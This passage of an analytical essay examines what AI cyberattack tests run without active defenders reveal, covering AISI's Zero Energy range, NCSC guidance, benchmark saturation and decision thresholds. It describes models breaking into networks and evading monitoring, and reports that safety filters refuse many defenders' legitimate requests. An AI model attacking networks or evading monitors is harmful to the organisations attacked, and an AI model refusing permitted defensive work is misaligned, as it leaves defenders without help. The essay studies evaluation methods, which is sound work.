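There is a less obvious trap in dividing up a national budget. In the example with losses 100 times larger at watched organisations, the unwatched ones suffer 29% of the true loss. An official who applies a single success rate to everyone will calculate their share as 4%, and it makes no difference whether the rate is 60% or 6%. A single rate leaves out the fact that unwatched organisations are ten times easier to break into. An official who assumes the worst about every target thus ends up neglecting the small ones, just as badly as an official who assumes that every target has good defenders. (A sensible government would also ask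 where each pound prevents the most harm. That probably favours small firms further, since basic protections are cheap.)

When AISI published the Zero Energy findings, the NCSC had to decide how to use a result from a test without defenders. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, came out the same day and told organisations of every kind that their risks had changed. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British enterprise networks. The NCSC was most worried about networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

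It took the missing defender into account. It warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and thought such attacks would probably be detectable. But it still told organisations to act without waiting for a defended test. That was right for most of them, because detecting an attack requires someone to be looking for it, and most small firms have nobody doing that.

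Organisations would also want to follow nearly all of the NCSC's advice whether the models' success rate on networks watched by a SOC was 6% or 60%. The NCSC asks them to begin with whatever they expose to the internet, and to remove what doesn't need to be there. It also asks them to replace or disconnect any exposed system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that somebody may already have broken into it. After that come passkeys or a second proof of identity, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

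The exception is the request to patch exposed systems within hours. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Only about a third of British businesses have a policy of installing updates within 14 days. A small firm can't test that many patches at that speed, and untested patches cause outages. Taking a service off the internet is a one-time job that makes its patches much less urgent, so it is probably the better first step for a firm without IT staff.

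### Protecting critical infrastructure

An electricity network or a hospital group is closer to the other end of the table. It is more likely to have defenders and a break-in could cost far more, so a 60% rate from an undefended test could overstate its expected loss several times. Its managers still have reason to worry, because NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and says years of "tech on the cheap" have left old weaknesses in place.

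Learning that the success rate is 6% instead of 60% does little to help these organisations decide what to do. If ten separate groups each make one attempt and each has a 6% chance, at least one gets in 46% of the time. At 0.6% per attempt, the figure is about 6%. These calculations assume that the defenders learn nothing from earlier attempts, which is too pessimistic. The two rates could justify quite different spending on barriers between the office network and the machinery. A test without defenders can't show which rate is right, because both are compatible with a success rate of 60%, or 100%, on an undefended range.

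This is the strongest case for testing against active defenders, as AISI and Sperisen and colleagues recommend. It is also where such tests are most demanding. By the same 95% standard as before, ruling out a 6% success rate takes about 60 failed attacks in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, the computing would cost only about $10,000. But 60 attacks of 15.4 hours each would occupy a SOC for more than 900 hours, or over five weeks around the clock, and its analysts would get better at recognising the attacker over that time. AI defenders would be much easier to reset and rerun, but they would not show how well an operator's own staff would do.

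An operator could run five attacks on a copy of its own network and measure how long its team took to notice the intruder and how far the intruder had got by then. This takes far fewer runs than estimating a success rate. The operator could then compare the detection times with the 5 to 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on Zero Energy.

Most ranges also end before the attacker reaches the machinery. On Zero Energy, for example, success meant obtaining a password hash. An attacker who wants to cut off electricity still has to get from the office network to the control systems and make them do something harmful. When an undefended test leaves out this last stage, it has a second reason to overstate the danger of a physical disaster, and adding a SOC to the range would not fix it.

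### Tracking progress once models solve the tests

Tests without defenders can still show how fast the danger is growing if their results are off by a constant factor. If the success rate without a defender were always ten times the rate with one, both would double together, and a government that wanted to track that growth could use the cheaper test without a defender.

But the ratio probably changes. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Zero Energy rose from none of the runs to all of the completed ones, while the average on Irregular's evasion tasks hardly changed. If evasion is what limits an attacker on a watched network, the danger to such networks rose by much less than the Zero Energy results suggest. On the other hand, GPT-6.2 Astra finishes in about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time, which could give it a large advantage on watched networks that their equal success rates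 don't show.

A separate problem is saturation, where every new model succeeds nearly every time and the test can no longer be used to compare them. AISI predicted in April that this would happen to environments without defences, and it happened sooner than the institute had hoped. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

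AISI and Sperisen and colleagues both see active defenders as the next step. Saturation alone doesn't make defenders necessary, because testers can keep an undefended test informative by choosing harder targets. Irregular's real-product challenges have no defender either, and GPT-6 Astra left most of the Medium and Hard ones unsolved. Harder undefended tests measure how well models find flaws, which matters to software makers. The better reason to add defenders is that staying unnoticed and outrunning a response are different skills, which hardening the targets further won't measure.

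Time and cost also remain informative after the success rate reaches 100%. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168 between the two Astra models. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measurement system based on this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that advanced AI is dangerous mainly because it makes the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They would track the costs of those stages across a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of groceries.

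To choose their tests, the researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven common patterns, such as phishing and ransomware. For each pattern, they looked for the stages that take attackers the most time or skill, then chose tests aimed at those stages. Their results are out of date, since the model they used, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges, but their method is less dated. A company can't decide what to buy from a high score on a puzzle about taking programs apart, but a sharp fall in the time or skill needed to, say, move between machines suggests where to put the next barrier.

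A cost index built only from undefended tests would still leave out the consequences of failure on a monitored network, where an attacker who gets caught may lose the foothold and have to start again. The existing measures are also unlikely to yield a single trend. Siddik presents three of them side by side (working exploits, success on cyber tasks, and the length of software tasks that models can complete) but declines to combine them because they measure different things on different scales.

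### False alarms and missed dangers

Decisions have to come before the defended tests do, so it matters what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there was no need, *M* the net loss from failing to act when the danger was real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a 5% chance that the danger is real. If the two do equal harm, that chance, *p*, has to be above 50%. A test without defenders can raise *p* but leave it uncertain, which is often enough to justify easy precautions but not disruptive ones. Asking administrators for a second proof of identity takes little effort and also helps against human attackers. Switching off a hospital's remote access for a month could easily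 do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

A missed danger can be hard to tell from a false alarm for months. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The NCSC did not report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks until late November. A company that had secured its exposed systems in June would have looked overcautious for about five months. It is still unclear whether those attacks have increased total harm, so the rise only partly vindicates the warning.

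False alarms about models hurt defenders, who use the same models as attackers. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models as the companies tried to limit misuse. Hugging Face's investigators had the same problem during a real intrusion. Siddik treats it as a general weakness of safety filters. A company that overstates a model's danger and tightens its filters in response may therefore hinder attackers who depend on that model but make other attackers more likely to succeed.

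OpenAI has tried to reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, which lowers *F* in the formula. A lower *F* justifies being cautious with the public version on weaker evidence, although vetting works better for security firms than for a small business that has just discovered a break-in.

If testers always assume the worst, people who hear their warnings can't tell when the evidence of danger has become much stronger. The argument for assuming the worst is reasonable, because models improve every few months, their limits have tended not to last, and AISI calls its results a floor. But if testers assume that every attack that works without defenders would work anywhere, they reach the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although AISI had seen the first take over only a weakly defended network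 and the second take over a hardened one.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe another way worst-case thinking can waste effort. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could fool image-recognition software, and more than 7,700 later papers on the subject cite that work. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to do harm in a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask. The comparison is a fair warning about research priorities, but it fits AI hacking less and less well because criminals are already using AI to hack.

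Whether a decision can be undone is a better guide than a blanket rule. OpenAI can tighten its filters or withdraw a model from its service if a defended test turns out badly, so it can reasonably release in stages and learn from each one. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, can't take them back. A missed danger would then be permanent, while a false alarm would delay release by a few months, so a success in an undefended test gives that developer a much stronger reason to wait.
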